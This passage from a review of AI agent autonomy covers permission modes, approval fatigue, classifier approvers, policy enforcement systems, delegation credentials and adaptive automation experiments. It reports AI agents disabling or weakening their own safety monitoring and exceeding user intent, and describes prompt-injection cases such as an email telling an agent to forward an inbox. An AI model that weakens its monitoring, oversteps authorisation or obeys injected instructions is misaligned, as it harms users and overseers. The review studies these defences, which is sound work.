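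Users can also approve particular actions in advance, such as running the tests. This matters most when the agent runs unattended. If the developer leaves Claude Code to fix the bug overnight without choosing a mode, it starts in Manual mode and refuses any action that would need the developer's approval. It can read the discount code but can't repair it unless the developer has already approved the edits.

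OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved away from having their agents ask users frequent questions. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed a policy that made Codex ask before running almost any command. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team accounts in August 2026, and later for interactive sessions on nearly every kind of account. OpenAI is stricter with its own staff in one respect, because the configuration it has published for them doesn't allow full access.

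### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the role that remains for the user. Their example is a request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT. The model, tools and computer are the same at every level:

- Operator: the user plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request.
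- Collaborator: the user and the agent agree on a plan and divide the work. The user can edit the agent's work or take over any part of it.
- Consultant: the agent leads and asks the user which topics to explore further. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
- Approver: the agent asks only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential.
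- Observer: the agent does everything. The user can read its activity log and switch it off.

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, distinct from capability. Bradshaw and colleagues similarly separated self-directedness from self-sufficiency. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision.

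Permission modes support the main claim, since the same model can run in all of them, but they fit the five roles less well. Auto mode makes the user an approver, and plan mode makes them something between a collaborator and a consultant. In manual mode, the user may approve every edit while leaving all the planning to the agent. Even with permissions bypassed, the user can interrupt and redirect the agent, so they are more than an observer. Feng and colleagues mostly describe autonomy as the developer's decision, but permission modes let the user make much of that decision.

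They propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find an agent's level, evaluators would first run it without help, then add human involvement until it succeeded. This test partly mixes two things that the paper separates, since an agent may need help because its designers made it ask or because it can't do the task. Other work has adopted the roles anyway, including *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses them to help companies sort their own agents by risk.

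### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much independence people give agents. Its main samples were about 500,000 Claude Code sessions and nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on Claude. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't read the conversations, so they had Claude classify them.

Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. But the longest 0.1% of runs lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, before becoming somewhat shorter. The increase was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, so better models probably weren't the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent with bigger tasks.

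People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one uninterrupted stretch of work.)

Claude stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it requested approval. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

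For the customers' agents, 73% of actions seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes inferred human involvement where there was none. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

All of this evidence comes from one company's products, and there is less independent evidence. Anthropic cites a survey by Pan and colleagues, who found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by humans. It also cites Sarkar's finding that experienced developers are more likely to accept code written by agents.

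### Approval fatigue

Average use of Claude Code is 20 hours a week, according to a later report by Anthropic, so users may see many permission prompts. People who see too many prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users accepted 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

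These rates don't prove that anyone was careless, because most requests are harmless. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex's automatic reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves about 99% of requests.

In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when that prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more others. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so real users may refuse more often. But their refusal rate would have to be much higher for the prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

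Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permissions bypassed. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had approved every command beginning with "python", which can run almost any program. One user's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals. OpenAI advises users to pre-approve only narrowly defined commands, because broad rules often remove the boundary that the reviewer is supposed to enforce.

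### Letting a second model approve

In Claude Code's auto mode, the second model is a classifier that reviews most actions other than reading files and editing the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so these can't influence its decision. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, because they may contain an attacker's instructions.

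As Anthropic describes it, the classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it would block. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first step alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two steps together wrongly blocked 0.4%. Adding the second step also lets through a few more of the dangerous actions. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

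Here is how often automatic approvers missed dangerous actions in various tests:

| Approver | Test | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Claude Code | Simulated attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic made improvements | 7% |
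| Codex | Simulated actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% |
| Codex | Simulated attacks through hidden instructions | 0.7% |

These tests are too different to rank the products. The 17% figure is useful because it comes from real actions, but it is imprecise because there were only 52 of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

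In the tester experiment, the classifier blocked 800 commands that people had approved, and people blocked six that it had allowed. Adding a human check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Auto mode encourages longer runs, which give an agent more chances to do harm. But at these rates, the classifier would let through more dangerous actions than the testers did only if the agent attempted nearly eight times as many.

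A comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for riskier work.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with permissions bypassed, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance.

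Anthropic's two posts are compatible because they compare auto mode's classifier with different users. The earlier one calls auto mode arguably a step back for someone who approves every action carefully, and the later one presents it as safer than manual approval by a typical user. According to the tester results, few people are careful enough to be better off with Manual mode, but Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

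### Do experienced users monitor, or stop checking?

Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee agents, but have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. This would explain why automatic approvals and interruptions both increase with experience.

The figures are consistent with that, but they don't show it. A turn without approval prompts can last longer, which gives the user more time to interrupt, so the rise from 5% to 9% could happen without anyone paying closer attention. The figures are also averages, so the people who approve everything may not be the ones who interrupt. The reasons for interrupting also have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). Anthropic doesn't mention dangerous actions in any of the five reasons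 it lists, though some corrections may have prevented one.

People still do some checking, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They probably stop reading individual prompts but still care whether the work is going in the right direction. That is good enough for a clumsy bug fix, which the developer can undo, but it doesn't help much if the agent deletes a database in a second.

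A direct test would be to insert a dangerous action into a session that an experienced user was only monitoring, and record whether the user stopped it in time. The experience of Patriot crews, who were trained to trust their system, suggests that many users would not. Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, and the evidence on prompts supports this position. It is still unknown whether monitoring is an adequate replacement, and Anthropic benefits commercially if its agents can work for longer.

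### The argument against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people grow as users give up more control. The researchers, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, reviewed agent products and research, and considered how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Small errors can build up over many steps, and wider access to accounts and files gives attackers more to exploit. An agent that is usually right also leads people to trust it when it is wrong. The researchers cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

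They found clear benefits from some autonomy, but no benefit from full autonomy that would justify the risks. They therefore favour semi-autonomous agents that people can reliably override.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation. Whether that is accurate depends on how "fully autonomous" is defined. Mitchell and colleagues define it as being able to write and run code beyond predefined constraints. Their scale puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top, which would include Claude Code even in Manual mode, but the words "beyond predefined constraints" narrow the definition to something more like Codex with full access on an ordinary computer. By Feng's definition, an agent that works in a sealed sandbox with no user involvement is fully autonomous, although it can't get past its constraints.

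Feng and colleagues suggest that full autonomy could be justified in a closed environment, where the agent's mistakes can't affect the outside world, or for work so complicated that human intervention would make the result worse. The closed environment is hardly an exception, since it is itself a constraint. The complicated work is an exception, but somebody would have to show that people were making the results worse, and the agent could still do harm while producing better ones.

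Other people want full autonomy for its own sake or for what it might achieve. Some hope that fully autonomous artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system too. Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents will eventually deserve the same permissions as employees. Those permissions would go well beyond today's defaults, but employees also work within limits, so granting them needn't mean full autonomy in Mitchell's sense.

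In the tester experiment, people who kept the power to approve each command let far more dangerous ones through than the classifier did, which is evidence against the claim that giving up control always adds risk. But handing approvals to a separate model, under rules that people wrote, still leaves checks in place, and Mitchell's argument is much stronger against removing them. Anthropic's documentation makes a similar distinction, recommending that users bypass permissions only in isolated environments, such as a container without internet access. The company's usage figures don't show how many of the sessions that started with permissions bypassed were isolated.

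## Can rules hold an AI agent to what was delegated?

A permission mode settles who approves an agent's actions, but it doesn't define the job. Suppose the owner of the online shop has a second agent that keeps packaging in stock. The owner lets it pay suppliers on an approved list, as long as each payment is under $50. Like a KAoS policy, this sets a limit and leaves the rest to the agent. The owner could rely on instructions, on the model's training or on separate software to enforce it:

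| Where the rule is | How it works | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The instructions | The model reads the limit along with the rest of its task | The model may overlook or misread it, or follow a conflicting instruction that an attacker has hidden in an email |
| The model's training | The developer trains the model to stay within what users have authorised | The training may not hold in an unfamiliar situation, and it can't include every shop's own limits |
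| Software outside the model | A program checks the supplier and the amount before each payment | The program enforces exactly what the rule states, even if the owner meant something else |

Only the outside software can guarantee that the agent won't make a particular payment. Instructions and training can't, because a language model may respond differently when someone rewords a request. A program that compares an amount with 50 always gives the same answer for the same amount, but it can't work out whether the shop needs more boxes, which the model can at least attempt.

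### Checking each action before it runs

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for writing such rules. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. A rule makes the agent ask first if the recipient isn't a verified family member, in case it picks a new colleague who is also called Bob. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The shop's rule would look like this:

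- Trigger: the agent is about to make a payment.
- Check: the amount is $50 or more, or the supplier isn't on the list.
- Enforcement: ask the owner.

A developer or a language model writes the rule's check as a short program. Enforcing the rule could mean ending the task, running a prepared action or making the model reconsider its plan.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, apply rules to an agent's tool calls, the structured requests by which it sends an email, reads a file or pays a bill. Each rule names a tool and allows or forbids its use under certain conditions. Here, one rule would allow payments under $50 to listed suppliers. When the agent tries to pay someone, Progent does the following:

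1. It finds the rules about the payment tool.
2. It applies the rules that forbid payments. If one matches, it blocks the payment.
3. It applies the rules that allow payments. If one matches, the payment goes ahead.
4. If no rule matches, it blocks the payment.

After a refusal, Progent can end the task, refer the matter to the user or send the agent an error message. It normally sends the error message, which gives the reason and encourages the agent to finish the task another way.

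AgentSpec lets an action through unless a rule stops it, while Progent blocks an action unless a rule allows it. If the shop later gives its agent a tool for issuing refunds, AgentSpec's rule about payments won't apply to it, and the agent will be able to refund any amount. Progent will block every refund until somebody writes a rule allowing refunds.

### Rules that change during a task

Blocking by default requires someone to list everything a task needs, which is often impossible at the start. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice requests. At first the agent needs permission only to find that email. The email asks it to summarize recent emails and post the summary to a workplace chat, so the agent then needs permission to read them and to post. One of those emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox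 to a stranger. The legitimate request and the attack both reach the agent in emails, so it can't tell them apart by where they came from.

Progent has a language model write the first policy and propose changes as the task proceeds. A solver, a program that settles questions of logic, then compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

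A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change is automatic only if the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't. Lowering the shop's limit from $50 to $40 would be automatic, but raising it to $60 would need approval. Replacing one supplier with another would also need approval, even though the list stays the same length. An attacker could still fool the model into proposing a looser policy, but the policy can't take effect until a person approves it, either directly or through a setting they chose.

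### How well the checks worked

The researchers tested both systems on collections of simulated tasks:

| System and test | Measure | Without rules | With rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progent, AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent, ASB | Attacks that succeeded | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentSpec, robot tasks | Hazardous tasks carried out | 0–79%, depending on the hazard | 0% |
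| AgentSpec, robot tasks | Safe tasks completed | 58.6% | 54.3% |

Progent achieved this while leaving the agents about as good at their ordinary tasks. AgentSpec's rules prevented some safe tasks. For example, one rule keeps the robot from pouring water on a laptop by allowing it to pour only onto listed objects, such as houseplants. The rule would also stop it from pouring onto a harmless object that nobody thought to list.

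In the main Progent tests, the researchers assumed a careless user who approved every looser policy. The solver's guarantee therefore made no difference, and the results mostly show how well the language model GPT-4o wrote the policies. The first policy, with no later changes, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%.

The approvals could add protection if the user were more careful. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so the user would see far fewer prompts than in Claude Code's Manual mode and might read them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's results could lead Progent to relax its restrictions, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. The solver detects when a change relaxes the restrictions, but it can't detect a mistake by the person who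 approves the change.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun report that AgentSpec caught over 90% of unsafe code. Across 25 kinds of risky request, its rules flagged 333 of the agent's 422 code runs, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the code turned out not to contain the requested fault. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they looked harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary. This matters if each one interrupts a user.

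The researchers had also written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the result is weak evidence of how well rules catch risks that nobody has described. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a sample of cases caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases. Its rules for the robot caught only 71% of the hazards.

### What a $50 limit leaves out

The shop's rule can be perfectly enforced and still fail its owner. Here are five payments the agent might attempt:

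| Payment | Under the rule | What the owner would want |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $32 for boxes from a listed supplier | Goes ahead | Pay |
| $20 for tape from an unknown website | Blocked | Don't pay |
| $52 for boxes from a listed supplier, on the day the shop runs out | Blocked | Pay |
| $45 for labels from a listed supplier, for the fifth morning in a row | Goes ahead | Don't pay |
| $40 for a desk lamp from a listed supplier | Goes ahead | Don't pay |

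An agent could plausibly buy too many labels by accident. If the stock count changes only when a delivery arrives, the agent finds too few labels every morning and orders more. After five mornings it has spent $225, although every payment was within the $50 limit. The owner set that limit to keep mistakes small, but it caps each payment and not the total.

A weekly limit of $100 would stop the third order. AgentSpec's checks can use an agent's earlier steps, but each morning's order may be a separate task, so it is safer to keep the total in a shared record. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a payment protocol that enforces limits on both single payments and totals, and reserves the money before a payment goes ahead. Without the reservation, two agents could each see $55 left in a budget, each place a $45 order, and together overspend by $35.

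The lamp is harder to exclude. The owner could have the program check product codes too, but somebody would have to keep the list up to date. Even a perfect list wouldn't help if a supplier's web page led the agent to buy the more expensive of two suitable tapes. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't prevent such manipulation, because the agent needs permission to buy tape to do its job. Progent also doesn't check what the agent writes, so it wouldn't detect a misleading summary of the week's spending sent to the owner.

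### Proving who sent the agent

When a program sends the supplier an order and claims to be buying for the shop, the supplier can't inspect the shop's rules. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues that the supplier should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person gave it the permissions it is using.

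The mechanism can be similar to the one that lets a calendar app read someone's calendar. The owner issues the agent a credential, a digital document that the supplier can check. The credential should have a limited scope, such as ordering packaging for up to $50, and an expiry date, so that a forgotten agent eventually loses its authority. The owner also needs a way to revoke it early, which works only if suppliers check that a credential is still valid before accepting an order.

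Companies have begun to build parts of this for payments. According to *Provable Authority*, Visa's protocol proves an agent's identity to merchants, while Google's has the user sign a mandate tied to a particular transaction's contents. If someone changes the amount or the goods, the signature no longer matches. *Provable Authority* proposes checking an agent against the same record of authority that an organisation uses for its human staff, and issuing a credential that works for just one transaction.

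A credential identifies who is responsible for an order, but it does not show whether the order is sensible. The agent that buys labels every morning has a valid credential each time, and so does an agent misled by an attacker.

### When one agent delegates to another

The shop's agent might hand part of its work to a courier company's agent, which might in turn ask another agent to compare prices. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that existing methods for splitting up such work rely on simple rules of thumb and handle changes and unexpected failures badly. Their framework, developed at Google DeepMind, treats delegation as a series of decisions about who gets a task and what passes with it, including authority, responsibility and accountability. It also calls for clear roles and boundaries, a clear understanding of what the delegator intends, and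 ways for the parties to establish trust. It covers both people and AI agents, as delegators and as delegates.

In the shop's case, suppose the owner lets the buying agent spend $100 a week until Friday, and it delegates the delivery to a courier agent. Several things have to hold for the owner's limits to survive the handover:

| What passes on | Sensible condition | What happens otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
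| Scope | The courier agent may do only things that the buying agent may do | The buying agent gives away authority it never had |
| Budget | The courier agent's spending counts towards the same $100 | Two agents with $100 each can spend $200 |
| Expiry | The courier agent's authority also ends by Friday | The delegated work outlives the original permission |
| Revocation | Revoking the buying agent's credential also revokes the courier agent's | The owner stops one agent while the other continues |
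| Accountability | Each credential records who issued it | Nobody can trace a bad order back to a person |

Software can check the condition on scope, because it is the same comparison that Progent makes between an old policy and a new one. Accountability is harder, because a complete record shows that the owner authorised the buying agent and that the agent chose the courier, but not who should pay if the parcel goes to the wrong address. As Bradshaw and colleagues insist, only people can bear that responsibility, so the owner and the courier company have to agree on it beforehand.

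The purpose of a task can also become less clear along the chain. If the owner wants cheap delivery because the parcels aren't urgent, and the buying agent passes on only "cheap", the courier agent may choose a service that takes a month, even though every credential in the chain is valid.

*AESP* (2026), a payment protocol, implements parts of the DeepMind framework in software. It applies eight fixed checks, has a queue for human review, and uses identity certificates and agreements that both parties sign. This combination makes sense because software handles the comparisons it can make reliably and a person can handle the rest.

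### Rules trained into the model

Developers try to cover what fixed checks miss by training models to behave well in general. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models that take more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

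The Spec also has a chain of command, which determines whose instructions take precedence. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. The shop's owner is a user here, so the agent should keep to the owner's $50 limit even if a supplier emails an instruction to ignore it.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version of the spec with the old. The new version adds that a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of its instructions, and should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action to someone else. The model must also support oversight, correction and shutdown. Users can now override the guidance on controlling side effects, which previously had the highest level of authority. Mowshowitz thinks the new version is close to the old one, and objects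 that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft asked for feedback on the draft. It intends the code to guide its models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

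Both documents state what the companies want their models to do, which may differ from what the models actually do. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Microsoft's draft is too new for there to be a record of how well its models follow it.

### Judgment where instructions run out

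The Model Spec gives a good reason not to rely on literal rules. A model that follows them mechanically is least useful in the cases nobody anticipated. But the Spec also warns against a model that privately decides what a person "really" wants, because it would replace that person's judgment with its own. It recommends that the model raise the problem and let the person decide. On the fifth morning, the shop's agent should point out that four orders of labels are still coming and ask whether the owner wants another.

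A model can ask whether an action is allowed only if it notices that there is something to ask about. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. Reading instructions generously can make a model more helpful, but it can also lead the model to misjudge what it is allowed to do.

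Judgment is much safer when it can only make an agent more cautious. If the agent wrongly declines to buy a fifth batch of labels, the shop runs short for a day or two. If the agent can waive the $50 limit, a mistake could empty the account, and an attacker has a reason to cause one. The owner can therefore let the agent buy less than the rules allow, or ask more often, and leave any exception to a person. The agent should not have permission to change the software that enforces the limit or the record of what it has done.

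A shop that runs out of boxes can wait for its owner to approve a $52 order. Requiring approval does more harm when the cautious choice is itself dangerous and nobody is available to approve an exception, as when the survey drone finds an injured person after losing its radio link.

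## Does it work better when the person or the machine changes the level?

The shop's owner has time to raise a $50 limit when the agent asks, but an operator with several drones in the air may not notice that one needs more or less freedom. Designers can fix the level of autonomy in advance, leave changes to the operator (adaptable automation), let the machine make them (adaptive automation), or allow both.

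A fixed level is the easiest to test and learn, but it will be wrong whenever conditions differ from what the designer expected. With adaptable automation, an operator who knows a convoy is about to arrive can take back a camera before anything goes wrong. But changing the level is extra work, and it is often needed when the operator has the least time. Adaptive automation is meant for those moments. The machine can respond to a problem the operator has missed, though it usually has less information about what the operator is trying to do.

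A person busy with several tasks could easily miss the right time to switch on an aid. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), 16 young adults supervised a simulated drone and a ground vehicle while answering radio messages. Occasionally, a target's icon moved on their map. They noticed 35% of these moves, and only 13% when the ground vehicle flashed a request for help at the same moment.

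### How a machine decides to switch

An adaptive system needs a trigger, a condition that sets off the change. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) treat the trigger separately from the change itself, since the same aid can come on for many different reasons. Parasuraman and colleagues list four kinds of trigger, which designers can also combine. The examples here are for the survey drone's operator:

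| Trigger | Example | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events | Three alarms sound within a minute | The operator is coping well, or struggles for a reason that nobody listed |
| Performance | The operator misses half the changes on the map | Help comes only after performance has dropped, or the software mistakes a change of plan for a failure |
| Physiology | Heart rate and pupil size suggest overload | The signal is noisy and differs from person to person |
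| A model of the operator | The current tasks usually overload people | This operator is better or worse than the model assumes |

Claude Code uses an event trigger when it goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row. Events are attractive triggers because they are easy to detect, but they reveal little about the person. Most researchers would prefer to use workload, though *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* acknowledges that the concept is hard to make concrete. Physiological measures are a direct way to assess workload, but *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) considers it technically infeasible for now to turn the raw signals into reliable decisions about automation.

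The machine also needs a rule for switching back. Suppose the drone's software takes over the cameras when the operator's score falls below 50%. With less to do, the operator scores 70%, so the software returns the cameras and the score drops again. A designer can stop this cycle by requiring a higher score before the software returns the cameras or by setting a minimum time between changes. Either remedy slows the system's response when the operator's situation really has changed.

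### Adaptive aid against fixed aid

In their main experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues tested whether help works better when it depends on the person's performance. Another 16 young adults each flew twelve five-minute missions, in which software could identify the drone's targets for them. In some missions the software stayed off. In others it came on halfway through, either for everyone or only for people who had noticed fewer than half of the first four changes on the map.

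| Measure | No aid | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map changes noticed, second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly, second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The adaptive aid did significantly better than the fixed one on map changes and workload, but not on the questions. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the advantage to its sensitivity to differences between people and from moment to moment.

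That explanation doesn't fit the procedure well. The 16 participants flew 64 missions with the adaptive aid, and the software withheld it in only four, never when the workload was high. In the other 60, it came on at the same point as the fixed aid and did the same job. Better targeting can therefore hardly account for such a large gain, which may be due to chance or some other difference between the conditions. The experiment is good evidence that the aid helped, but weak evidence that adapting it added to the benefit.

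Perhaps any change of level helps, because it recaptures the operator's attention. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested this idea with two groups. The level of autonomy changed with the person's performance in the first group, and with time, regardless of performance, in the second. The groups did not differ significantly in performance, which casts some doubt on the view that it matters what triggers a change. But the first group had significantly more changes, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the trigger. Ruff and colleagues recommended a follow-up that pairs participants, so that one person's performance sets the timing of the changes for both.

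### The person against the machine

A third experiment, unlike the first two, let some people change the level themselves. Its 36 participants trained for three hours on a simulated process-control plant, then ran it for four hours, partly in loud noise. Participants in one group set the level. In the second group, events triggered the changes, and in the third, each participant's performance triggered them.

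No group clearly performed best. The people who set the level themselves managed the plant more actively and reported more self-confidence. Those whose performance triggered the changes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two groups. This may be because having a machine take work away whenever you do badly is stressful.

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, let the person and the software share the job of switching. Their robot could drive itself to a chosen point or follow a joystick. The software compared the robot's speed with the speed that an ideal planner would expect, and smoothed the gap over time:

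Eₜ = 0.06*e*ₜ + 0.94Eₜ₋₁

Here *e*ₜ is the latest gap and Eₜ is the smoothed one. In the first version, the software switched drivers when Eₜ passed 0.07 metres per second. If the robot stood still when it should have been moving, the gap was 0.1, and the software switched after 20 such readings in a row. A single bad reading added at most 0.006 to Eₜ. Even so, this version switched far too often in a pilot test. The final version used less abrupt thresholds and did not switch while the robot was reversing, since the driver was probably getting out of a tight space.

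In the simulated test, sensor noise hampered the software in one area and a puzzle distracted the person in another. The test on a real robot took place in a university building, where participants had to find stuffed animals that stood for disaster victims. A meerkat represented a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one.

| Test | Who could switch | Time to finish | Workload score | Switches |
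| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation, 16 people | Person | 418.5 seconds | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Simulation, 16 people | Software | 392.3 seconds | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Simulation, 16 people | Both | 374.2 seconds | 33.2 | 13.6 |
| Real robot, 12 people | Nobody (joystick only) | 366.3 seconds | 38.9 | None |
| Real robot, 12 people | Person | 327.9 seconds | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Real robot, 12 people | Both | 349.5 seconds | 29.9 | 15.1 |

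In the simulation, results looked much better when the person and the software could both change the level than when only the person could. Practice may explain some of that difference, because the same 16 people had tried the person-only arrangement seven months earlier. The comparison between shared and software-only switching is fairer, because each person tried both in the same experiment, in varying order. Participants finished faster with shared switching, though they found it slightly harder work. On average, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes when switching was shared.

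In the real-robot test, which also varied the order of the conditions, the advantage of sharing the switching disappeared. People were significantly faster when only they could switch levels than when they had only the joystick. When the software could switch too, their speed did not differ significantly from either other condition.

Chiou and colleagues blame conflict between the driver and the software over control. When a driver moved closer to a hazard sign to read it, the software detected a departure from the planned route and took over, and the driver switched straight back. The figures fit this account. People made about 11.7 switches per run, compared with 9.1 when only they could switch, and the software made another 3.4. Runs with more switches by the software also took longer, though this could equally be because it stepped in more often for people who were already struggling.

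The software had the same purpose in both tests, but the person's goal often differed from the software's assigned goal in the building and rarely did in the simulation. A performance trigger can measure how far someone is from a goal only while that goal stays the same.

### Asking before taking over

A machine could avoid some of these conflicts by proposing a change and waiting for consent. Vogl and colleagues compared this with taking over without asking, in a study of 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. In a simple cockpit simulation, the pilots tracked a target, managed fuel, watched warning lights and answered the radio, all at the same time. A model predicted their workload from the combination of tasks, and the software chose which task to automate. In half of the sessions, the pilot had to agree before the software took over the task.

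Consent had a large effect on how well the pilots understood what was going on. It made no reliable difference to their workload, so the extra decisions apparently added little burden. Vogl and colleagues also found a benefit for trust on a combined measure, although the pilots' own ratings of the automation did not differ significantly. Among the individual measures, the clearest difference was that pilots spent less time watching the fuel system after agreeing to automate it, which is good only if the automation is reliable enough to need less watching.

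The experiment also varied how much the display revealed about the automation's state and reasons. Displays that revealed more raised the pilots' workload and worsened their grasp of the situation, contrary to the researchers' prediction. This supports Miller's argument that explaining everything uses up the effort automation was supposed to save.

In both arrangements the machine chose the moment and the task, so the result doesn't show that pilots would have done better by initiating the changes themselves. It does suggest that a machine can monitor for overload without having the power to act on it. Vogl and colleagues recommend asking for consent by default and forcing takeovers only in emergencies.

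### Calhoun's case for adaptable automation

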